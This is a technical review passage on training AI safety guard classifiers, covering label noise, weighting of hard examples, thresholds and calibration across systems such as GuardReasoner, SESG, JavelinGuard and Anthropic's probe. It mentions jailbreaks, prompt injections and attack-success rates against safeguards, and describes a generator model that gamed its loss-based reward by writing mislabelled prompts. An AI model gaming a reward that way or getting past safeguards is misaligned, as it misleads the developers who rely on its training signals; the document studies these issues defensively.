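Boosting has the longest history of putting weight on errors. It combines many simple classifiers, and trains each one with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, a well-known version, an example's weight is $e^{-z}$, where z is the combined score in favour of its label. Suppose a new classifier gets a share r of the total weight wrong and joins the combination with a coefficient a. The weight of its errors grows by a factor of $e^{a}$, and the weight of the other examples shrinks by the same factor. AdaBoost chooses the a that makes the new total as small as possible:

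$$\min_a \left[(1-r)\,e^{-a} + r\,e^{a}\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{2a} = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At an error rate of 10%, this ratio is 9, so one round raises the weight of a misclassified example ninefold relative to a correctly classified one. The misclassified examples go from a tenth of the total weight to half. After a second round with the same error rate, an example that was wrong both times has 81 times the weight of one that was right both times. A mislabelled example that every classifier gets "wrong" soon dominates. The formula at the start of this section doesn't compound weights in this way, and its cap sets a maximum weight.

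*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that random label flips can also defeat boosters that weight errors less steeply than AdaBoost does. The theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, for which the loss on an error keeps rising as the model gets more confident in it. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) notes that this family includes the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips below one half, there is a dataset that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong once the flips are added.

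The dataset has just four examples, all of which belong to the positive class, "unsafe". Each has two features, and g is a small positive number:

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | g | −g |
| Puller | g | 5g |

The classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and answers "unsafe" if the sum is positive. Feature 1 alone is enough to classify every example correctly. But if its coefficient is large enough to give confident answers for the last three examples, the classifier becomes extremely confident about the first, and any copy of that example with a flipped label has an enormous loss. The compromise with the lowest loss relies more on feature 2, because the puller's value of 5g on that feature outweighs the values of the two penalisers. The classifier then wrongly labels both penalisers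 "safe". Stopping training early or limiting the size of the coefficients does not prevent this.

Two papers respond to the theorem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which a booster with a non-convex loss coped with randomly flipped labels. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) attribute the failure to the linear classifier rather than the convex loss. They show that boosting with the same losses on the same four examples learns the best possible predictor at any noise rate if the model is, for example, a decision tree.

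The second reply matters more for guards. They are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, so the theorem doesn't predict that re-weighting will ruin them. A flexible model can fit a wrong label without misclassifying similar examples, so it is more likely to memorise the wrong label, and extra weight speeds this up. The theorem is more relevant to developers who train only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

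### Weights fade as the model fits the data

With flexible models, there is also the opposite risk that the weights will have no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. The result was the same when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

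The reason is that the pull, now w(p − y), is close to zero once the model fits an example, even with a weight of 6. If each example's logit could move independently, then late in training the logit of an example with a weight of 6 would be ln 6, or about 1.8, further toward its label than that of an ordinary example. That gap would raise a score from 0.73 to 0.94 if the ordinary example's logit were 1, but it would make no practical difference if the logit were 20. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

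Weights change the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the end result is the same with or without weights.

Guard models usually train for only a few epochs, so weights should still have an effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, and with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A developer who trains for longer should check that the weights still change the results.

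Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, preserved some of the effect of weighting, while dropout did not. A developer who uses the penalty has to tune it together with the weights, because the strength of one determines the effect of the other. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect, but it discards real data.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the logit grows. They replace it with a loss whose gradient shrinks more slowly, as a power of the logit. The logit of a more heavily weighted example then stays larger than the others by a constant ratio instead of a constant amount. On image tasks, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy. The drawback for a guard is that developers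 would have to correct its scores before reading them as probabilities.

Training only the last layer is a middle case, because a single layer often can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but need to be larger than the usual ratio of class frequencies. Let π be the share of the rarer class, and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of training examples. For a squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

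$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

With 20% unsafe examples, 1,000 input features and 10,000 training examples, the ratio of safe to unsafe examples is 4, but the formula gives unsafe examples a weight of 5. If the training set has 2,500 examples or fewer, no finite weight equalises the errors between the classes. By the same analysis, weighting is better than balancing the classes by removing safe examples, especially when data is scarce.

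### Setting the weights from costs

The ratio between the two error-type weights should reflect how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. Call their costs $K_{FN}$ and $K_{FP}$. Passing an input with a true unsafe rate of η costs $\eta K_{FN}$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-\eta)K_{FP}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$\eta > \frac{K_{FP}}{K_{FP}+K_{FN}}.$$

If missing a harmful example is four times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag everything with a probability of harm above 0.2. A developer can train with plain cross-entropy and set the threshold to 0.2, or weight the classes 4:1 and keep the threshold at 0.5. With the weights, the average gradient is zero when 4η(1 − p) = (1 − η)p, where η is the probability that an example is harmful and p is the guard's score. At η = 0.2, p is 0.5. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a similar rule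 for changing the proportion of negative examples in the training set, and *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) weights test examples by the relative severity of the two errors.

Every factor in the formula affects this ratio. In the worked example, a persistent missed harm gets a weight of 12 before the cap and a persistent false alarm gets 3, which is the intended 4:1. The cap reduces the ratio to 8:3. Lowering $\lambda_{FN}$ to 2 and $\lambda_{FP}$ to 1 would give weights of 8 and 2, restoring the ratio without raising the cap. Class balancing also affects the ratio. Weighting the classes 4:1 because only 20% of the data is unsafe has the same effect as a cost ratio of 4. If the developer then multiplies by another 4 for error costs, the combined ratio is 16, and the guard will flag anything it scores above 1/17, or about 0.06.

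The weights also have to make sense for real traffic. The guard in the first section caught 900 of 1,000 unsafe requests a day and flagged 9,990 safe ones. If a missed harm is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, catching those 900 requests makes up for only 3,600 false alarms, so the guard is worse than no guard. It is better than no guard only if a missed harm is more than 11.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

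The cost rule holds exactly for class weights, but error-type weights can break it for disputed prompts. Suppose two prompts each appear many times in the data, labelled by different annotators, and 45% of the labels are "unsafe" for the first prompt and 55% for the second. A first model scores them 0.45 and 0.55. The "unsafe" copies of the first prompt then count as missed harms and get a weight of 3, while the "safe" copies of the second count as false alarms and get a weight of 1.5. After retraining, the ideal scores are 0.71 and 0.45, so the guard flags the prompt that fewer annotators considered unsafe and passes the other. This problem doesn't affect prompts on which all annotators agree, which is another reason to add no weight to disputed ones.

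If the aim is only to trade false alarms for missed harms, moving the threshold is easier than retraining. The developer takes a labelled validation set that resembles real traffic, weights each error by how serious it is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. This takes minutes and lets each customer have a different setting. It works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as unsafe inputs tend to score higher than safe ones. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), a study of 45 classification tasks, treats the value of threshold tuning as well established. It cites a comparison in which tuning worked more consistently than class weights or SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic examples of the rare class.

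A threshold can't change the order of the scores, though. If the frog question scores 0.8 and the beehive prompt 0.3, any threshold that catches the second also flags the first. Only further training can fix that, so weighting persistent errors may be worthwhile here. Weights are also an option for guards that output only a verdict, or whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. The same applies to guards with a third label, such as "controversial", because the simple threshold rule covers only two classes, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out. For other guards, the developer should tune the threshold first and add weights only if the guard still misses too many harms at an acceptable false-positive rate.

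## What guard models trained on weighted hard examples have gained

Guards trained with extra weight on hard examples have usually improved. The gain is under one F1 point in fairly well-matched comparisons, and larger where developers changed several things at once. None of these developers trained the same guard on the same hard examples with and without the weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. Of the two cleanest experiments, one weighted categories of harm and the other weighted individual tokens, rather than hard examples.

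### Extra weight for mixed verdicts

GuardReasoner's training has two stages. The guard first learns to write out its reasoning and a verdict. It then trains only on hard examples, meaning those for which its sampled verdicts were mixed. This second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one output to another. For each hard example, Liu and colleagues randomly pick one output with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. The loss is

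$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma(A - B), \qquad A = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(\text{right output})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{right output})}.$$

A measures how much more likely the right output has become since the stage began, and B is the same quantity for the wrong output. The function σ turns a logit into a probability, and β is a constant. The weight α depends on how many of the sampled outputs were wrong:

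$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}},\, \gamma).$$

Norm rescales the difference to lie between −γ and γ. With γ set to 0.2, weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest example counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. For example, if the guard produced four outputs per example and the rescaling were linear, one wrong verdict would give a weight of 0.8, two would give 1 and three would give 1.2.

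An example with four wrong verdicts would get no weight, because there is no right output to prefer. The rule is the same for missed harms and false alarms.

The table shows how F1 changed in the second stage, in points:

| Model size (parameters) | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −1.39 | +1.32 | +2.98 | 81.01 to 81.98 |
| 3 billion | +0.80 | +1.45 | −0.23 | 81.94 to 82.61 |
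| 8 billion | +0.74 | +0.94 | +0.42 | 83.34 to 84.04 |

The averages rose by 0.97, 0.67 and 0.70 points. The smallest model's gain came entirely from the refusal task, which involves detecting whether an assistant declined a request. The model's average over the two harm tasks stayed at 78.5.

No run sets γ to zero, which would keep the second stage but switch off the weights. The closest comparison changes the source of the hard examples. Using only the guard's own hard examples produced gains of 0.52, 0.21 and 0.25 points. Adding hard examples from three other guards made the gains two to three times as large under the same weighting rule. The choice of examples therefore mattered, probably more than the weights, which vary only from 0.8 to 1.2.

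Liu and colleagues also added more ordinary supervised training to the second stage to keep the model from collapsing. That training could also explain some of the improvement. All of these gains are much smaller than the 6.3 points that training on written reasoning added to the smallest model's average.

*Safety Through Reasoning*, the NVIDIA study that gave a guard extra copies of prompts it classified correctly in two or three of four attempts, found a gain of similar size. The researchers left out prompts that the guard classified correctly once or never, which are more likely to have wrong labels. After a second round of training on the enlarged dataset, the guard's average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for the guard trained once on the full dataset. On benchmarks with custom safety policies, its average F1 was slightly lower, at 0.875 compared with 0.878.

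Random variation could explain much of this gain. When the researchers trained guards on different random subsets of 5,000 examples, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.005. They also did not run a second round with extra copies of randomly chosen prompts, so more training alone might have produced the same gain. They trained one guard, without extra copies, to answer both with and without written reasoning, and it scored 0.846 and 0.847 in the two modes.

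### Why the easy examples still matter

A developer could go much further and train only on hard examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in SESG, a system that the security company Sangfor uses to update a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. When a new kind of threat gets past the guard, language models write about 4,000 training examples for it, half harmful and half benign. SESG then filters these examples and retrains the guard.

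The filter works as follows:

1. The current guard classifies each new example eight times.
2. An example counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or the guard's average confidence is 0.8 or lower.
3. SESG keeps every hard example.
4. It adds some easy examples of each label. For the label that the guard handles better, it adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones. For the other label, it adds a quarter as many.

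The last step offsets a bias in the hard examples. Sangfor's original guard missed most requests for help with gambling, so the hard examples for that threat were mainly harmful. It also flagged two thirds of benign role-play prompts, so the hard examples there were mainly benign. Training only on these mistakes could make the guard flag benign gambling prompts and miss harmful role-play prompts.

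Ming and colleagues compared several filters on these two threats. All figures are percentages, and FPR is the false-positive rate:

| Training examples | Gambling: recall | FPR | F1 | Role-play: recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 42.58 | 17.79 | 52.42 | 97.38 | 66.87 | 84.12 |
| All 4,000 | 96.92 | 2.01 | 97.32 | 97.62 | 1.40 | 98.46 |
| Hard only | 89.92 | 8.77 | 90.06 | 89.37 | 3.11 | 89.37 |
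| Hard and easy, rates reversed | 96.64 | 8.02 | 94.00 | 95.32 | 1.40 | 97.26 |
| Hard and easy, SESG's rates | 98.88 | 1.50 | 98.61 | 97.70 | 1.71 | 98.44 |

Dropping the easy examples, which the guard already classified correctly, lowered F1 by 8.6 points on gambling and, according to the table, by 9.1 on role-play. The role-play figure is probably too high, because the reported F1 of 89.37 is identical to the recall and doesn't fit the false-positive rate. The other rows imply that the test set has about half as many benign prompts as harmful ones. With that ratio, the F1 would be about 93.6 and the drop about 5 points, which is still large.

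Reversing the rates lowered performance by 4.6 points on gambling and 1.2 on role-play. In both cases, the guard got worse on the label it had previously handled better, with more false alarms on gambling and more missed harms on role-play. A developer who gives hard examples a very large weight risks the same problem, because the easy examples then have little influence on training.

The main benefit of SESG's filter was that it reduced the number of new examples needed for training. With 69% of the new gambling examples, the guard scored 1.3 points higher than with all the data, and with 56% of the new role-play examples, it scored the same, so the filter did not clearly improve performance. The data saving grows with each new threat because SESG retrains the guard from scratch each time, using the examples it kept for all earlier threats.

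In practice, the whole system handled 14 of 15 new threats from April to June 2026, usually in 16 to 24 hours each, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff had needed. Over the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe, the guard's average F1 on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8. These results reflect the combined effect of automated data generation, filtering and retraining.

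### Larger penalties for missed harms

SESG adds a corrective stage when the retrained guard's F1 on the new threat is between 90 and 95, or when its F1 on an earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points. The stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the guard produces several outputs for each prompt and learns to favour those that receive higher rewards than the others. In this stage, SESG penalises false negatives more than false positives, and multiplies each penalty by the share of the prompt's outputs that were wrong.

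SESG used this stage in two of its six updates. F1 rose from 92.65 to 96.65 on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. In the role-play update, F1 also rose by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the four earlier threats, but it fell from 73.19 to 68.67 on requests disguised with mathematical symbols, which were not yet in the training data. In the classical Chinese update, F1 on one untrained threat rose from 69.35 to 71.29, so the effect on unfamiliar threats is unclear.

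Ming and colleagues compare the guard with and without the whole stage, which adds three more passes over all the accumulated data, but they do not compare unequal penalties with equal ones.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the penalties did much. Suppose that each right verdict on a prompt earns a reward of 1, each wrong verdict earns −c, and a share w of the verdicts are wrong. The standard version of GRPO subtracts the average reward for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation:

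$$\text{average} = 1 - w(1+c), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = (1+c)\sqrt{w(1-w)}.$$

The adjusted rewards are then

$$\text{right: } \sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}.$$

The penalty c cancels out. If two of eight verdicts are wrong, the adjusted rewards are 0.58 for the correct verdicts and −1.73 for the wrong ones, whether c is 1 or 10. Every mistake on an unsafe prompt is a false negative, so a larger penalty for false negatives has no effect within that prompt's group of outputs. Neither does multiplying the penalty by the prompt's error rate, since all its outputs share that rate. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the rewards are equal and the guard learns nothing from them, even though the penalty is at its highest.

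SESG also gives smaller rewards for correct formatting, so the cancellation would not be exact. The penalties would matter more in a version of GRPO that skips the division or applies the weights after it. A developer who wants unequal penalties should check how the training software adjusts rewards.

The NVIDIA researchers also tried GRPO, but it made their guard worse. They trained the guard on difficult examples and tried different penalties for false positives and false negatives, because reinforcement learning tended to make it miss more harms. They also varied the learning rate, the number of outputs per prompt and several other settings. Their best run improved F1 by 1% on one set of harmful responses but reduced it by 1–2% on every other task, lowering the average by 1.1%.

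The results may differ because SESG's corrective stage used all the accumulated data, including easy examples, while NVIDIA's used only difficult ones. SESG also had more specific weaknesses to correct, since its guard was learning one new threat at a time from examples written for that purpose. NVIDIA's guard was already a strong general one.

### Training on generated hard examples

Instead of weighting existing hard examples, a developer can generate new ones. Ilin and colleagues first trained a small classifier on three cleaned safety datasets. They used its losses to select examples that were hard but probably not mislabelled, and trained a larger language model to write similar ones. The larger model produced 10,000 new examples, on which they trained the classifier further:

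| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 11 points while AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, rose by almost 5. The classifier got better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones, but worse at separating them at its fixed threshold. On HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, recall rose from 72% to 78%, so the classifier had probably begun to give higher scores in general. Higher scores improve recall on HarmBench but cause many false alarms on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. A higher threshold might have recovered the lost F1.

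The improvement in ranking is encouraging, but it may come from the extra training alone rather than from the difficulty of the new examples. Ilin and colleagues did not compare them with 10,000 ordinary generated examples.

A later attempt to make the examples even harder used the classifier's loss as a reward for the generator. The generator soon began to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and vice versa, which earned a high reward because the labels were then wrong. If the classifier gives a harmless prompt a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the loss is only 0.01 when the label is "safe" but 4.6 when the label is "unsafe". Writing a prompt that doesn't match its label is much easier than writing a correctly labelled prompt that fools the classifier.

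With this reward, the final classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.566 and its AUPR was 0.776, both slightly lower than without it. After a second round, they fell to 0.470 and 0.694, which was worse than before the classifier was trained on any generated examples. Weighting examples by loss carries the same risk, but a generator increases it because it can keep producing new label errors.

### Focal loss and weights for categories of harm

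*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) reports larger gains from guards trained with focal loss. The guards detect jailbreaks, which try to override a model's safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in other text. The simplest guard, Sharanga, uses plain cross-entropy. Mahendra uses focal loss with γ = 2, and Raudra uses it with γ = 3.

Raudra also uses weights of 1.5 and 1.0, which appear to apply to its two labels, jailbreak and prompt injection, and not to missed harms and false alarms. Datta and Rajasekar chose γ, the weights and the learning rate together by testing different combinations on a validation set.

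They built some of the guards on more than one encoder, the pretrained model that turns text into numbers. The table gives F1 averaged over the malicious and benign classes:

| Benchmark | Sharanga, ModernBERT | Mahendra, ModernBERT | Raudra, ModernBERT | Sharanga, EuroBERT | Raudra, EuroBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.758 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| ImprovedLLM | 0.873 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
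| BIPIA | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.880 |

With the ModernBERT encoder, the guards with focal loss did far better than Sharanga on the first two benchmarks. On JavelinBench, a set of difficult cases that Datta and Rajasekar wrote, F1 rose from 0.866 with Sharanga to 0.932 with Mahendra and 0.953 with Raudra. But Mahendra and Raudra also have more layers and combine information from the words in a prompt differently. Mahendra took about twice as long to train as Sharanga on the same type of hardware.

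The EuroBERT results suggest that focal loss was not essential. Sharanga with EuroBERT used plain cross-entropy and still nearly matched the best guards on ToxicChat and ImprovedLLM. Switching from Sharanga to Raudra on that encoder raised F1 by only 0.009 and 0.001 on these benchmarks, respectively. EuroBERT is larger than ModernBERT, which may have helped.

On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts, the ModernBERT version of Sharanga missed 15 attacks and raised no false alarms. Mahendra missed 6 but raised 13 false alarms. That could be a good trade if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, but lowering Sharanga's threshold might have had a similar effect.

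*Baszta* (2026) tests weights in a more controlled way, on a Polish classifier with five categories of harm. Its developers added category weights to the focal loss and kept the data, training schedule and all other settings fixed. Each weight was 1 minus the category's share of positive examples, so rarer categories counted more. Self-harm had a weight of 0.94 and sexual content had 0.82.

The average score across categories rose on data similar to the training set but fell on unfamiliar prompts, and calibration got worse. The drop may not apply to other data, because the average on the unfamiliar prompts depended heavily on one category, crime. The test also concerns rare categories, not hard examples. Even so, it shows that a weight can improve validation results without improving a guard's performance on new kinds of input.

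### Weighting tokens instead of examples

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that re-weighting can make a guard more robust. The paper describes safeguards developed at Anthropic to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One part is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. It updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer midway.

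The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a harmless answer may begin in exactly the same way. With equal weights on all tokens, the probe would learn to score such an opening at about 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token t by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}},$$

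where $z_t$ is the probe's logit for "unsafe" and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. They set τ to 1. Tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm get the most weight.

Suppose an exchange has only three tokens, with logits of −4, −4 and 2. The third gets 99.5% of the weight:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.72 | 0.15 |
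| Safe | 0.72 | 2.12 |

The loss barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening of an unsafe exchange as harmless. In a safe exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss. This suits a guard that monitors an answer as it appears, because one false alarm is enough to block the rest. Training still corrects missed harms. If every token in an unsafe exchange has a low logit, the weights still add up to 1, and training raises the score mainly at the most suspicious tokens.

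Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token could not trigger an alarm. To measure the effect of each change, they trained probes with neither, with each one alone and with both. They set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get round the safeguards. Each change by itself reduced the number of successful attacks, and the combination worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding.

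Because all the probes had the same refusal rate, the improvement can't come from flagging more conversations. But the weights solve the problem of one label covering many tokens. They don't give whole examples more weight for being hard, so the result is little help in deciding how much weight a persistent error should get.

### What else changed in each system

The table lists each system's gain alongside the other changes that could explain it:

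| System | Rule | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues | Weights of 0.8 to 1.2, depending on the number of wrong verdicts | 0.67 to 0.97 points of average F1 | Choice of examples, preference training, more supervised training |
| NVIDIA guard, *Safety Through Reasoning* | Extra copies of prompts classified correctly two or three times out of four | 0.7 points of average F1 | A second round of training |
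| SESG's filter, Ming and colleagues | All hard examples and some easy ones | 1.3 points of F1 on gambling, none on role-play, compared with using all the data | Size of the training set and balance of labels |
| SESG's corrective stage, Ming and colleagues | Larger penalties for missed harms and for prompts with more wrong verdicts | 4 to 5 points of F1 on the new threat | Reinforcement learning and three more passes over the data |
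| Apple classifier, Ilin and colleagues | Training on generated hard examples | F1 down 11 points on ToxicChat and up 2 to 3.5 on three other benchmarks | 10,000 more examples and further training |
| Mahendra and Raudra, Datta and Rajasekar | Focal loss, with label weights in Raudra | From 6 points of F1 lost to 12 gained, with ModernBERT | Layers and method of combining words |
| Polish classifier, *Baszta* | More weight for rarer categories of harm | Higher average score on familiar data, lower on unfamiliar prompts | Nothing |
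| Anthropic's probe, Cunningham and colleagues | More weight for tokens with high "unsafe" scores | Fewer successful attacks at the same refusal rate | Nothing in the test of the weights alone |

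## What flips and weights do to the scores, and how to correct them

A change in a classifier's scores can be mistaken for a change in its ability. After training on hard examples, the Apple classifier's F1 on ToxicChat fell even though it ranked prompts better. Flips and weights both move scores predictably. Symmetric flips pull them towards 0.5, and class weights shift them all in the same direction. A developer can largely undo both effects after training. Giving extra weight to errors is riskier because it can make the classifier rank disputed inputs in the wrong order, which adjusting the scores can't fix.

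### Guards are miscalibrated to begin with

The nine guards in the calibration study by Liu and colleagues were mostly overconfident, with average ECEs of up to 29% on prompts and 28% on responses. The researchers then tried three corrections that need no retraining.

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a constant T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The researchers chose T for each guard on XSTest, a small benchmark, and used it on all the others. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and treats any leaning in its answer as bias. If the blank gets a score of b, the method multiplies every input's odds of "unsafe" by (1 − b)/b. Batch calibration does something similar with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled inputs, and it raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards that classify prompts. These are the average ECEs, in per cent, that Liu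 and colleagues report for those six guards with the other two methods:

| Guard | Prompts, original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses, original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
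| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

Contextual calibration did best on prompts and temperature scaling was the safer choice on responses, but most of the improvements are under 3 points.

Contextual calibration can leave a model worse calibrated, as it did with WildGuard on one benchmark. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a score of only 0.005, so the method multiplied the model's odds by 199, which turned a score of 0.005 into 0.5. On HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, this cut the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, which contains many safe prompts, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

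Some of the miscalibration arises because the three Llama Guard models score a response partly on its prompt, and no rescaling can remove that cause. When the researchers replaced responses with a blank, the models gave the blank a 62–63% probability of being safe if the prompt was safe, but only 16–29% if the prompt was unsafe.

Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* reports average ECEs for thirteen guards, from 8.8% for its own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. The benchmarks differ from those in the earlier study, so the averages aren't directly comparable. The results on OpenAI Moderation clearly show that a guard can rank inputs well but still give them badly placed scores. The largest Qwen3Guard model had almost the same AUPRC as Llama Guard 3 (86.2 vs. 87.3), but a much lower F1 score (68.5 vs. 79.1) and a much higher ECE (26.9%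 vs. 7.1%). Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which counts "controversial" inputs as unsafe, and this probably explains part of the gap.

Calibration also depends on the format of the input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested public guards on unfamiliar formats, such as records of an AI agent's actions and inputs that come with their own policy. Every guard had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of these formats. They then trained a small guard on several versions of each case (a prompt, a conversation, an agent's log), with a loss that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Its average ECE on the unfamiliar formats was 35 points lower than the starting guard's, though they also changed other parts of the training.

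### Flips squeeze the scores

Flips at a rate of ε turn a true unsafe rate of η into an ideal score of s = ε + (1 − 2ε)η, so the correction is

$$\eta = \frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With 5% flips, a score of 0.86 is corrected to (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90. Real classifiers sometimes give scores outside the ideal range, such as 0.97, which would become 1.02, so the developer has to limit corrected scores to between 0 and 1.

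The squeeze can be useful when a guard is overconfident. Suppose a guard trained without flips gives a score of 0.99 to a group of prompts of which only 90% are unsafe. If 5% flips lower that score to 0.94, the gap between score and frequency shrinks from 9 points to 4. But if 99% of the prompts really are unsafe, the same change creates a 5-point gap. The formula would restore 0.99 in both cases, so it suits a model whose only problem is the flips. An overconfident model needs a correction based on measured frequencies instead.

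Most of the evidence on calibration comes from outside safety and concerns label smoothing, which has the same average effect as fresh flips. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* reported in 2019 that smoothing improved calibration. Later results suggest that this depends on how overconfident the model was. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), Huang, Lu and Zeng found that fine-tuning language models to follow instructions made them overconfident, and that smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was clear in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller in the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. The researchers attribute this to small models with large vocabularies being less able to become overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026)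 found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language it studied, so a guard built on an instruction-tuned model may well start out overconfident.

Smoothing had the opposite effect on photographs of the seabed. In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025), it often raised the ECE by making the classifier underconfident. Temperature scaling then brought the ECE back to roughly its level without smoothing, so there was little reason to use smoothing for calibration.

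Smoothing can damage the order of the scores in practice, although in theory both smoothing and symmetric flips preserve it. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and let them decline to answer when their confidence was low. On ImageNet, the classifiers trained with smoothing could answer almost nothing if at most 1% of their answers were allowed to be wrong.

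The gradient explains why. For two classes, flips or smoothing change the average gradient from p − η to p − ε − (1 − 2ε)η, and the difference is

$$\varepsilon\,(2\eta-1).$$

At ε = 5%, flipping labels adds a downward push of 0.05 to the score of a plainly unsafe input and an upward push of 0.05 to the score of a plainly safe one. If the guard correctly scores a plainly unsafe prompt at 0.9, the pull towards its label halves, from 0.10 to 0.05. If the guard wrongly scores a harmless prompt at 0.9, the pull towards "safe" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, which slightly weakens the correction. Flipping therefore lowers the guard's confidence in correct predictions but not in wrong ones.

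Xia and colleagues repaired the ranking by dividing the logits by their overall size. This would not work for a guard with a single logit, because dividing it by its own size leaves only the verdict. A worse ranking matters most for guards that refer doubtful cases to people, because it would reduce the benefit of setting those cases aside. When Na set aside the half of cases on which a response guard was least confident, the guard's error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the remaining half.

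### Class weights shift the scores

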